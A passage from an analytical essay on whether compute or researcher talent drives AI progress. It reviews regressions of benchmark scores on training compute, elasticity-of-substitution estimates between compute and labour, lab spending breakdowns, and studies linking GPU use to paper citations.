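Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that comes to between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would then contribute 1.7 to 2.2 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, or roughly 66 to 87 per cent, rather than all of it. A separate Epoch AI list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI worked out many of the closed models' figures on that list from their benchmark scores, so those figures can't be used to test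 how well compute predicts scores.

Mertens and colleagues knew that the estimates were shaky and repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on them. The top model is then DeepSeek V3, with a listed compute of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the parameters it uses for each token add to the training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, is about 16 times lower, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 has 685 billion parameters, 18.5 times the 37 billion it uses for each token, so the study probably counted all of them.

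By Epoch AI's figure, compute rose only fivefold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3, which would account for about 0.55 of a 1.84-point rise in log-odds, or 30 per cent. This correction is rough, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the estimate of b. The published breakdown for this check also contains an error, since its parts add up to 1.2 but the stated total is 2.5. The check is therefore weak evidence that compute dominates at the frontier.

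The study may also have made DeepSeek look less skilled than it was by overstating its compute. Overstating a company's compute lowers its efficiency estimate, and DeepSeek's estimate is the lowest of the ten major developers.

### How much an extra unit of compute is worth

The 0.79 figure is an average over models of very different sizes. The team also ran the regression on the 122 models from major developers, and then separately on the half with less compute and the half with more. The table's third column shows the published coefficients for shared progress, converted into multiples of compute as before.

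| Sample | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 0.47 | 51 |

The estimates of 2.2 and 1.7 are too imprecise to distinguish from no progress. But for the larger models, which are closest to the frontier, extra compute helped much less, and shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 51. With these coefficients, compute would account for about 68 per cent of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, even using the study's own figure for GPT-4.5's compute. The true share could be higher, because if the study overstates the compute of the largest models, it understates how much extra compute helped.

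Compute and shared progress rose over the same years, so the estimates for them are linked. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same trade-off in its own decomposition. If compute helps less, better algorithms must have helped more to produce the scores that models reached. Using Meta's Llama models alone, the paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell fivefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to tenfold. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals about 3.5-fold a year, within that range.

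The equation also assumes that shared progress multiplies the value of compute equally for small and large models. But in training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching to transformers grew with scale. Nearly all of the 809 models are transformers, so some of the effect that the regression attributes to compute comes from a design that researchers had found earlier.

### What company know-how includes

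Company effects are the study's closest measure of talent, but they are least certain for the companies people most want to know about. The central estimate is that OpenAI got about ten times as much out of its compute as small developers did, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as much to 500 times as much. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are similarly uncertain.

Even a precise estimate of the company effect would combine researchers' skill with other advantages. Mertens and colleagues say these may include high-quality datasets and the use of larger models as teachers. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, from the earlier table, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron is about what the retraining alone would take, so it leaves out the far greater compute used to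 train the original model. The method was clever, but a group without a large model to cut down couldn't have used it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because their own training compute is a poor guide to what they can do.

Companies can also tune their models to a benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Such tuning takes skill too, but it may not improve a model's performance on other tasks.

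The regression counts only the compute used in the final training run, which is a small part of research compute spending. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent $141 million over a year. Excluding final runs, OpenAI had about 40 times as much as MiniMax to spend on experiments and other research. The regression counts whatever OpenAI learned from that work as know-how, even though it came partly from compute.

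Other biases overstate the effect of compute. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and thinks the companies with the most compute probably have the best talent too. The developer term can account for a company's advantage if it lasts throughout the period. But if a company hires better people in the same year that it buys more chips, the regression will attribute the resulting gains to the chips. The same happens if a company puts its best researchers on its largest models, as seems likely. Companies may also tend to shelve large models that disappoint, which would make big training runs look more reliable than they are.

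These biases work in opposite directions, and nothing in the data shows which is larger. The study is fairly good evidence that a company can't lead the field without a great deal of compute, but it can't show how much better a company's models would be if it hired better researchers and kept the same chips.

### Later models

The closest thing to a replication uses models released up to March 2026. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that the best 2 per cent of models reach at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted a curve to this ceiling in one period, then checked whether models from the next period rose above it. The ceiling barely moved on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5.

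They then tested another 2,400 open models, many of them newer than the leaderboard. The old ceilings mostly held, again with mathematics as the main exception. Mathematics improved mainly among models with a lot of compute, so better methods there didn't much help developers with little compute.

This supports the view that compute limits what a company can achieve on tests of knowledge, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Zhang and colleagues used much of the same leaderboard data. A ceiling also describes what the most successful developers achieved with a given amount of compute. Skill would show up mainly in the gap between those developers and everyone else, which the ceiling doesn't measure.

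Their results also suggest that using MMLU-Pro favours compute. Models that have only been pretrained already score close to the ceiling on that benchmark. They score well below the ceiling on mathematics and instruction following, so the later stages of training make more difference there. Even so, Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 73 to 75 per cent of the top models' scores on MATH Level 5.

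Reasoning models are harder to fit into this kind of comparison. The first ones came out in September 2024, and since then their best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of training compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. They say a proper analysis will have to wait for data on inference compute, which can make a substantial difference. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), a higher inference setting raised GPT-5.4 by 7.8 percentage points relative to the trend across companies, without retraining.

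The largest training runs no longer reliably produce the best models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at coding and search. Reasoning methods made this possible by reducing the pretraining compute needed roughly tenfold.

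A regression like the one above would count that saving as know-how. But Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI needed less compute for the final run partly because it had spent more on experiments beforehand.

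## Economic estimates: can researchers make up for missing compute?

OpenAI seems to have needed less compute for GPT-5's final run because it had used more on experiments. A lab might also need less compute for experiments if it employed more researchers, or better ones who choose and design each experiment more carefully. Economists study trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs.

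### The production function

Here the inputs are experiment compute, K, and researchers' labour, L. The output, F, is the amount of effective research, which determines how fast algorithms improve. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity form:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one caps output no matter how much of the other is available. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

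Suppose a lab with equal weights and one unit of each input, and so an output of 1, loses nine-tenths of its compute. If σ is 2, output is F = (½√K + ½√L)². The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so √L has to rise to 1.68 to restore the old output, which means 2.8 times the labour. If σ is 1, output is √(K × L), and the lab needs ten times the labour. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/F = ½/K + ½/L. The compute term alone equals 5, so output can't rise above 0.2 even with unlimited researchers.

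The last two columns of the table show how much the lab would gain from a little more of each input after losing the compute.

| σ | Output after losing 90% of compute | Labour needed to restore output | Gain from 1% more compute | Gain from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times | 0.24% | 0.76% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | Impossible | 0.91% | 0.09% |

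When σ is 0.5, the lab gains ten times as much from 1 per cent more compute as from 1 per cent more labour. For a lab with plenty of chips and a tenth of the staff, the reverse would be true. Even when σ is 2, one more unit of compute adds about three times as much to the first lab's output as one more unit of labour, because that lab has so little compute. As in the example of Ana and Ben, the scarcer input adds more per unit, and σ determines how much the shortage reduces output.

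The formula includes labour, but it accounts for talent only if a researcher who is twice as good counts as two researchers, which is a strong assumption.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024 that each covered one company in one year. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research would soon run short of compute for experiments, but σ matters for human researchers too.

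A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper. How far it shifts reveals σ:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by doubling the compute per employee, σ is 1. If they respond with six times the compute per employee, σ is about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

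But a given amount of compute may buy less research each year, because an experiment close in size to the newest models keeps getting more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

If a lab's research compute and training compute both rise tenfold, E stays the same. The factor x accounts for what labs can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. With this version, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

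Both results reflect the growing share of their money that labs spent on compute over the decade. The price of raw compute fell steeply relative to wages, so this shift in spending is consistent with labs substituting compute for researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and labs still spent a larger share on experiments, as they would if compute and researchers were complements.

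### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They note that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the correct input. But they have better data for the raw-compute version.

The data on research compute are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as its final runs that year, though the news report may have drawn the line between research and training differently. If the ratio was always wrong by the same factor, the raw-compute estimate would not change. But if the ratio rose over the decade, research compute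 grew faster than the data show, and the true estimate would probably be even higher.

The problem is worse for the near-frontier version. When research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. The figure of −0.10 means that headcount was almost unrelated to relative prices among lab-years with similar training compute. This is weak evidence that researchers and compute are strict complements, especially because the headcounts include sales and operations staff.

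Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and researchers complements, and the estimate of 1.49 is too imprecise to rule that out. The last row addresses reverse causation, since labs with a lot of compute may pay more because researchers are worth more there. One company has little effect on skilled wages in its area, so using those wages reduces this problem, and doing so changed the results little.

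A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and other colleagues. The paper calls the 2025 findings inconclusive, which seems right. The estimates also come from frontier labs, whose experiments have to grow with their models. A university group that studies small networks doesn't have to scale up its experiments in the same way, so the raw-compute version may describe its position better.

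### An earlier estimate from computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) tried to measure the same trade-off before large language models dominated the field. It studied image models published between 2012 and 2021. For 136 of these models, it compared the gain in accuracy over the standard baselines of the day with the compute used and the model's creators' skill.

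Unlike Whitfill and Wu, who counted researchers, they tried to measure talent. They trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records. The network compressed everything it used about the authors into a single number, which served as the measure of skill. On papers it had not seen, the network predicted more than 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations.

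Across both image tasks, 1 per cent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and 1 per cent more skill with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent. These figures don't show that skill matters twice as much, because skill has no natural unit. Squaring everyone's score would halve its coefficient without changing anything about the researchers. The score may also partly measure money, because the information about authors included their institutions' rankings and grants.

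The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1. They rely on an approximation that is exact only when σ equals 1, so the method is more reliable for small departures from 1 than for large ones. The estimates also include only the compute used to train each published model and exclude the failed attempts before it.

An elasticity of 1 remains a common working assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI systems. With these exponents, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need about 6.6 times the labour to make the same software progress. Tadepalli points out that a lab needs chips to tell good ideas from bad ones, and needs ideas to make good use of its chips.

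### Would slower researchers make a difference?

A thought experiment challenges the idea that compute alone holds research back. Two companies have identical clusters, but researchers at one take twice as long to think of an experiment, write the code and interpret the result. If compute were the only constraint, the slower company would lose very little, because its staff could still find enough experiments to fill the cluster. Critics of strict complementarity find this implausible, and frontier labs seem to agree, since they try to recruit fast, able people.

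The formula makes the objection more exact. If σ is 0.5 and a lab is so short of compute that doubling its labour would raise output by only 5 per cent, halving its labour would reduce output by only about 9 per cent. Anyone who believes that extra researchers would add almost nothing to such a lab should also believe that it could lose half its staff with little loss of output.

One reply is that labs avoid that position by hiring until they have enough people to use the cluster and buying chips until those people have enough to work with, so both inputs are scarce at once. If the inputs are perfect complements in exact balance, halving labour halves output, but doubling it adds nothing. With σ at 0.5 and equal spending on both inputs, a tenfold cut in labour reduces output by 82 per cent, while a tenfold increase doesn't quite double it. The slow company could therefore do badly even though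 a faster one would gain little.

Critics can answer that this balance would have had to last through a decade in which compute per employee rose enormously. It could have lasted if the compute needed per experiment grew at about the same rate. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version includes such growth, but only because they assumed a constant ratio of research to training compute.

Labour probably replaces compute more easily over years than over weeks. A team that loses most of its cluster overnight can't run the experiments it had planned. Given a year, it can choose other problems, design smaller tests and learn which results carry over to larger models. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different periods in mind.

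Slow researchers may leave chips idle, but researchers with poor judgement use them for experiments from which they learn nothing. Suppose a lab's output is the smaller of q × K and L, where K is compute, L is labour and q is how much the team learns from each unit of compute. Compute and labour are perfect complements in this model. A lab with people to spare can lose some of them without reducing its output, but if q halves, its output halves too.

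Whitfill and Wu hold their factor x fixed, but it can play the same role, because researchers may differ in how small a test they can learn from. If one team needs a hundredth of the frontier compute for a reliable test and another needs a thousandth, the second can run ten times as many useful experiments on the same cluster. Better researchers may therefore be a good replacement for compute even if simply adding more researchers is not.

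### What labs spend their money on

Labs' spending also shows how much they believe compute and staff contribute to research. A lab that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on compute as from the last dollar spent on staff. If it spends three times as much on compute as on staff, 1 per cent more compute costs three times as much as 1 per cent more staff and should add three times as much research. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to estimate each input's contribution from its share of spending. If a lab has misjudged the best mix, its spending still shows what it expected to gain.

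Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Compute made up 75 per cent of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax, 72 per cent at Z.ai and at least 59 per cent at Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from documents they published before selling shares to the public. Those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain. The staff totals include people who don't do research, so compute's share of research spending was probably higher. By the rule above, these companies expected to gain more from a small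 percentage increase in compute than from the same percentage increase in staff.

These shares are well above the 29 to 44 per cent that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for an efficient vision lab. When σ is exactly 1, the best share for compute doesn't change with prices, so a real increase would be evidence against that value. But the gap may only reflect different weights for vision research before 2022 and language models in 2025. σ also can't be estimated from a single year's share, because any elasticity can produce a 70 per cent share with a suitable weight. The share indicates the effect of a small change in the present mix, not the effect of losing nine-tenths of a lab's compute.

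Final training runs account for only a small share of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. The rest of the spending went to experiments at various sizes, generating training data and models that were never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation performed is smaller than their share of the spending.

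Knowledge can replace some of this spending. A company that learns from a rival's paper, or from a rumour, that a method works doesn't have to test all the alternatives. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger part of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and without those models the share drops to 12.2 per cent. Three companies are also too few to settle whether the prediction holds.

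Spending has grown very quickly since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending exceeded the total for the first half of the year, which was $8.9 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

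Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at frontier labs grew only two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Compute's share of Anthropic's budget has therefore probably risen, unless average pay rose by at least a third every year. But the compute totals include serving a fast-growing number of customers, which has little to do with researchers' needs. Labs also increasingly use research compute for AI labour, not only for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

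The labs may provide better figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. If several labs published their allocation every year, economists could use those figures instead of the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data.

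### What very high pay shows

Since 2025 companies have offered a few researchers very large sums, such as Meta's offer of $250 million over four years. A researcher is worth more to a lab that has more compute to direct, so we would expect high pay if compute were very important. High pay therefore doesn't show that labs are short of talent rather than compute.

In the production function, more compute raises the value of extra labour whether the two are substitutes or complements. If they have equal weights and start at one unit each, and compute then grows to 100 units, a small amount of extra labour adds 5.5 times as much output as before if σ is 2, ten times as much if σ is 1, and nearly four times as much if σ is 0.5. Rising pay therefore doesn't show whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements.

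Judgement about experiments has a similar effect, and its value depends on the size of the cluster. The Meta offer comes to $62.5 million a year, about 0.7 per cent of the $9 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on research compute in 2025. A researcher who helped a lab of that size get 0.7 per cent more out of its chips would be worth the salary. If the same researcher made the same improvement for a university group that rents four GPUs all year at two dollars an hour, it would be worth about $490.

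High pay is evidence that exceptional researchers are hard to replace with ordinary ones. For $62.5 million a year, a company could hire 100 people at $625,000 each. Offering that much to one person suggests that the company doesn't expect 100 others to do the same job, though it may also be paying for knowledge of a rival's methods. High pay is much weaker evidence that exceptional researchers could do without compute.

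### An experiment that could settle more

Existing data can't separate these explanations because labs choose staff, compute and pay together. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute as an experiment, so that the allocation doesn't depend on a manager's opinion of the team. They accept that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour.

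Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers alone, twice the compute alone, and twice both. If a manager answered that doubling either one alone would add nothing, while doubling both would double progress, that would suggest researchers and compute are perfect complements. If the manager expected doubling both to fall well short of doubling progress, the likely reason would be that parallel teams duplicate each other's work.

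For a lab that spends equally on researchers and compute, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 46 per cent if σ is 2, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 33 per cent if it is 0.5. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Having ten times the researchers would multiply output by 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8 respectively. These differences are much clearer, but the change is even further from anything a manager has seen. Questions about large cuts in compute, which some surveys have put to researchers, have the same advantage and weakness.

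A real experiment would avoid the guesswork, but it would still require measuring each team's progress, and a promising idea may take longer to show results than the experiment lasts. Teams would also have to keep their findings to themselves for a while, or those with few chips would benefit from the others' experiments. Changing the number of people on a team would measure the value of labour, not talent. To measure the value of talent, a lab would have to give researchers with different track records the same compute, then vary that compute at random.

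## Publication records: GPUs, citations and who gets published

Without such an experiment, researchers have turned to publication records, which cover thousands of people instead of a few large companies. The records list each paper's authors and citation count and, for a minority of papers, the GPUs used.

### Companies build the models, universities write the papers

In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models on Epoch AI's list, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But universities produced 68 per cent of the AI papers with known affiliations in 2024, compared with 11.5 per cent for companies.

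The two counts measure different work. A professor who writes a paper exposing a serious flaw in a company's model adds to the count of papers but not to the count of models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which charts the same model data, counts a model as a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30 per cent of the authors. A team of eight company employees and two professors counts as industry.

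Stanford HAI also identified the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Companies working alone wrote 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, although their share of notable models kept growing. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, and the list for 2024 will change as citations build up, so the drop may not mean that their chips have stopped helping them produce influential research.

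Universities used to build many of the largest models. From 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues selected the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Universities produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. The team left out models that were notable only for being widely used, because companies already have customers and universities don't. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

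The largest self-supervised model (one that learns by predicting parts of its own data) from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL. Its creators used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the model still took less than 1 per cent of the compute of industry's largest.

These figures show that universities have mostly stopped building the largest models. But the models were chosen for how much compute they used, so the figures mainly show who could pay for it and can't tell us whether university researchers have worse ideas.

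### What changed after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed used the unexpected success of neural networks in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest to study the effect of compute. If compute mattered, institutions with plenty of it should have gained ground afterwards at AI conferences, but not at conferences on subjects such as mobile computing.

They compared ten AI conferences with 47 other computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, using generalised synthetic control. This method estimates the trends that the other conferences shared, then uses the years before 2012 to measure how closely each AI conference followed them. Extending the trends beyond 2012 predicts how many papers each group of institutions would have published if the contest had changed nothing. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

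The table gives the average effect in papers per AI conference per year. The middle column counts every paper with at least one author from the group. The last column divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a joint paper by a company and a top university doesn't count in full for both.

| Group | Papers with any author from the group | Papers divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
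| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The middle column's estimates for universities ranked 51 to 200 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Ahmed and Wahed conclude that large firms and elite universities crowded out lower-ranked universities. Their calculation adjusts for the size of each conference, so the losses mean these universities published fewer papers than predicted, not necessarily fewer than before.

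The timing of the change is fairly convincing. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the method to two software engineering conferences or treated the contest as if it had happened in 2009. The effect on large technology firms was small at first and grew to about 180 papers per conference by 2019.

The evidence that compute caused the change is weaker. Most of the companies' gain came from joint papers with universities, which rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by eight. Companies gained about six times as many joint papers with the top 50 universities as with those ranked 301 to 500. Elite universities may have done well partly because the companies they worked with had chips, or companies may have chosen universities that were already doing the best work.

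Ahmed and Wahed also tested compute directly and found that as the compute behind the best-known models rose, firms published more at AI conferences and lower-ranked universities published less. But their measure of compute has one value per year, the same for every institution, so anything else that rose steeply in the late 2010s, such as companies' hiring of professors, could fit the results just as well.

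Besiroglu and colleagues compared topics instead, by counting words that suggest heavy use of compute, such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications across 25 areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in these words was associated with a 1.7 per cent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.8 per cent.

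A falling share doesn't mean academics left these topics. If universities write 80 of the 100 papers on a topic and companies then add 50 more, the universities' share drops to 53 per cent even though they write as many papers as before. A topic with commercial promise may also attract both companies and compute, without either causing the other.

At NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was, on average, five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30 per cent of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Determining whether better hardware goes with more influential papers requires data on individual papers.

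### GPUs and citations in language research

Chen and colleagues collected such data for 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.

The team used a language model to identify which GPUs authors used in their own experiments. The model read each paper in short passages, leaving out the introduction and the discussion of earlier work, where authors often mention other people's hardware. The team tested it on 400 hand-labelled papers, and it scored 0.88 at finding both the type and the number of GPUs, where 1 means no errors.

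They then calculated each paper's hardware capability by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the peak speed of that type of GPU. The median rose from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is what four A100s provide. Most of the rise came from newer chips and slightly larger groups of them. Even in 2025, only 12 per cent of the papers with a known number of GPUs used nine or more.

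Hardware capability was far more concentrated than influence. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top 20 per cent of papers by hardware capability had 84 to 90 per cent of the total. The same papers received 27 to 32 per cent of citations and 20 to 33 per cent of awards. If hardware were unrelated to influence, they would have received about 20 per cent of each.

This contrast could arise even if compute alone determined citations, so it does not prove that compute hardly matters. Suppose 20 papers use 64 GPUs each, 80 papers use two each, and every doubling of GPUs raises a paper's citations by 12 per cent. The 20 papers then have 89 per cent of the GPUs. Going from two GPUs to 64 takes five doublings, so each of these papers gets 76 per cent more citations than each of the others, and together they get 31 per cent of all citations. Citations are less unequal than hardware in this example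 because each extra GPU adds fewer citations than the one before.

Comparing individual papers is more informative. Among papers in the top fifth for capability, 14.5 per cent were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1 per cent of the rest. Papers with a lot of hardware were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be highly cited. But the remaining group was four times as large, so these rates imply that it produced about 71 per cent of the highly cited papers.

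### A real slope with little explanatory power

Papers whose research used more GPUs may also differ in other ways, such as topic and team size. To adjust for this, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile within its topic and year. The regression also controlled for the conference, team size and the number of organisations involved.

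Ten times the capability was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher (margin of error 1.3 to 5.8). That is the difference between out-citing 50 of every 100 comparable papers and out-citing 53 or 54. Adding capability to the regression raised its R², the share of the variation in percentiles it explains, by only 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point.

The slope and R² answer different questions. The slope gives the average difference in citations that goes with a given difference in compute. R² also depends on how much papers differ in compute, and on how much their citations vary for all other reasons:

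added R² = (slope × spread of compute ÷ spread of percentiles)²

Spread here means the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. For percentiles it is about 29 points. The published results imply that the spread of compute after the adjustments was about 0.53 of a tenfold step, or a factor of 3.4. A difference of that size moves a paper by 3.5 × 0.53, or about 1.9 points. Dividing 1.9 by 29 gives about 0.065, and squaring that gives 0.0042.

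Knowing a paper's hardware is therefore almost useless for predicting its citations. More compute could still help, because weaker outside influences on citations would raise R² without changing the slope. If the slope were causal, a group deciding whether to buy GPUs should weigh it against the price. Even then, going from four GPUs to 40 would move a paper ahead of three or four more papers in every hundred, which would be poor value for most university groups.

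The slope also depends on how one measures citations. OpenAlex, a public database of research, ranks papers by percentile within broader fields. On that measure, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a gain of only 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The gain in raw citations was 61 per cent, but a few extremely popular papers strongly affect that figure. It falls to 19 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which gives those papers less weight. Extra hardware may therefore be associated more with occasional highly cited papers than with steadily better ones.

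Papers that used more GPUs were also more likely to win awards, though only 111 of 5,357 papers won one. Using ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of an award. For a typical paper, that is the difference between a chance of about 2 per cent and one of about 3.5 per cent. Newer types of GPU made no clear difference.

### Comparing compute with authors' records

One of Chen and colleagues' checks comes close to a direct comparison of compute with talent. For 2,077 papers, they started with a model that had no hardware data and added the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the standing of its institutions and the pattern of collaboration. This raised R² from 0.090 to 0.133. Adding GPU capability raised it by only another 0.002. The authors' and institutions' records together added about 19 times as much as hardware did.

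The comparison isn't quite fair to compute, because it sets several measures of the authors and their institutions against one rough measure of hardware. A famous author may also get more citations for an equally good paper. The same figures leave more than 86 per cent of the variation in citations unexplained, so neither hardware nor past success predicts very well which accepted papers other researchers will cite.

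The adjustment reduced the slope for capability only from 3.1 to 2.7 points. If talent accounted for most of the link between GPUs and citations, the drop would probably have been larger, provided the records measure talent well. They probably miss much of it, especially for students who have published little.

### Foundation-model papers and their authors

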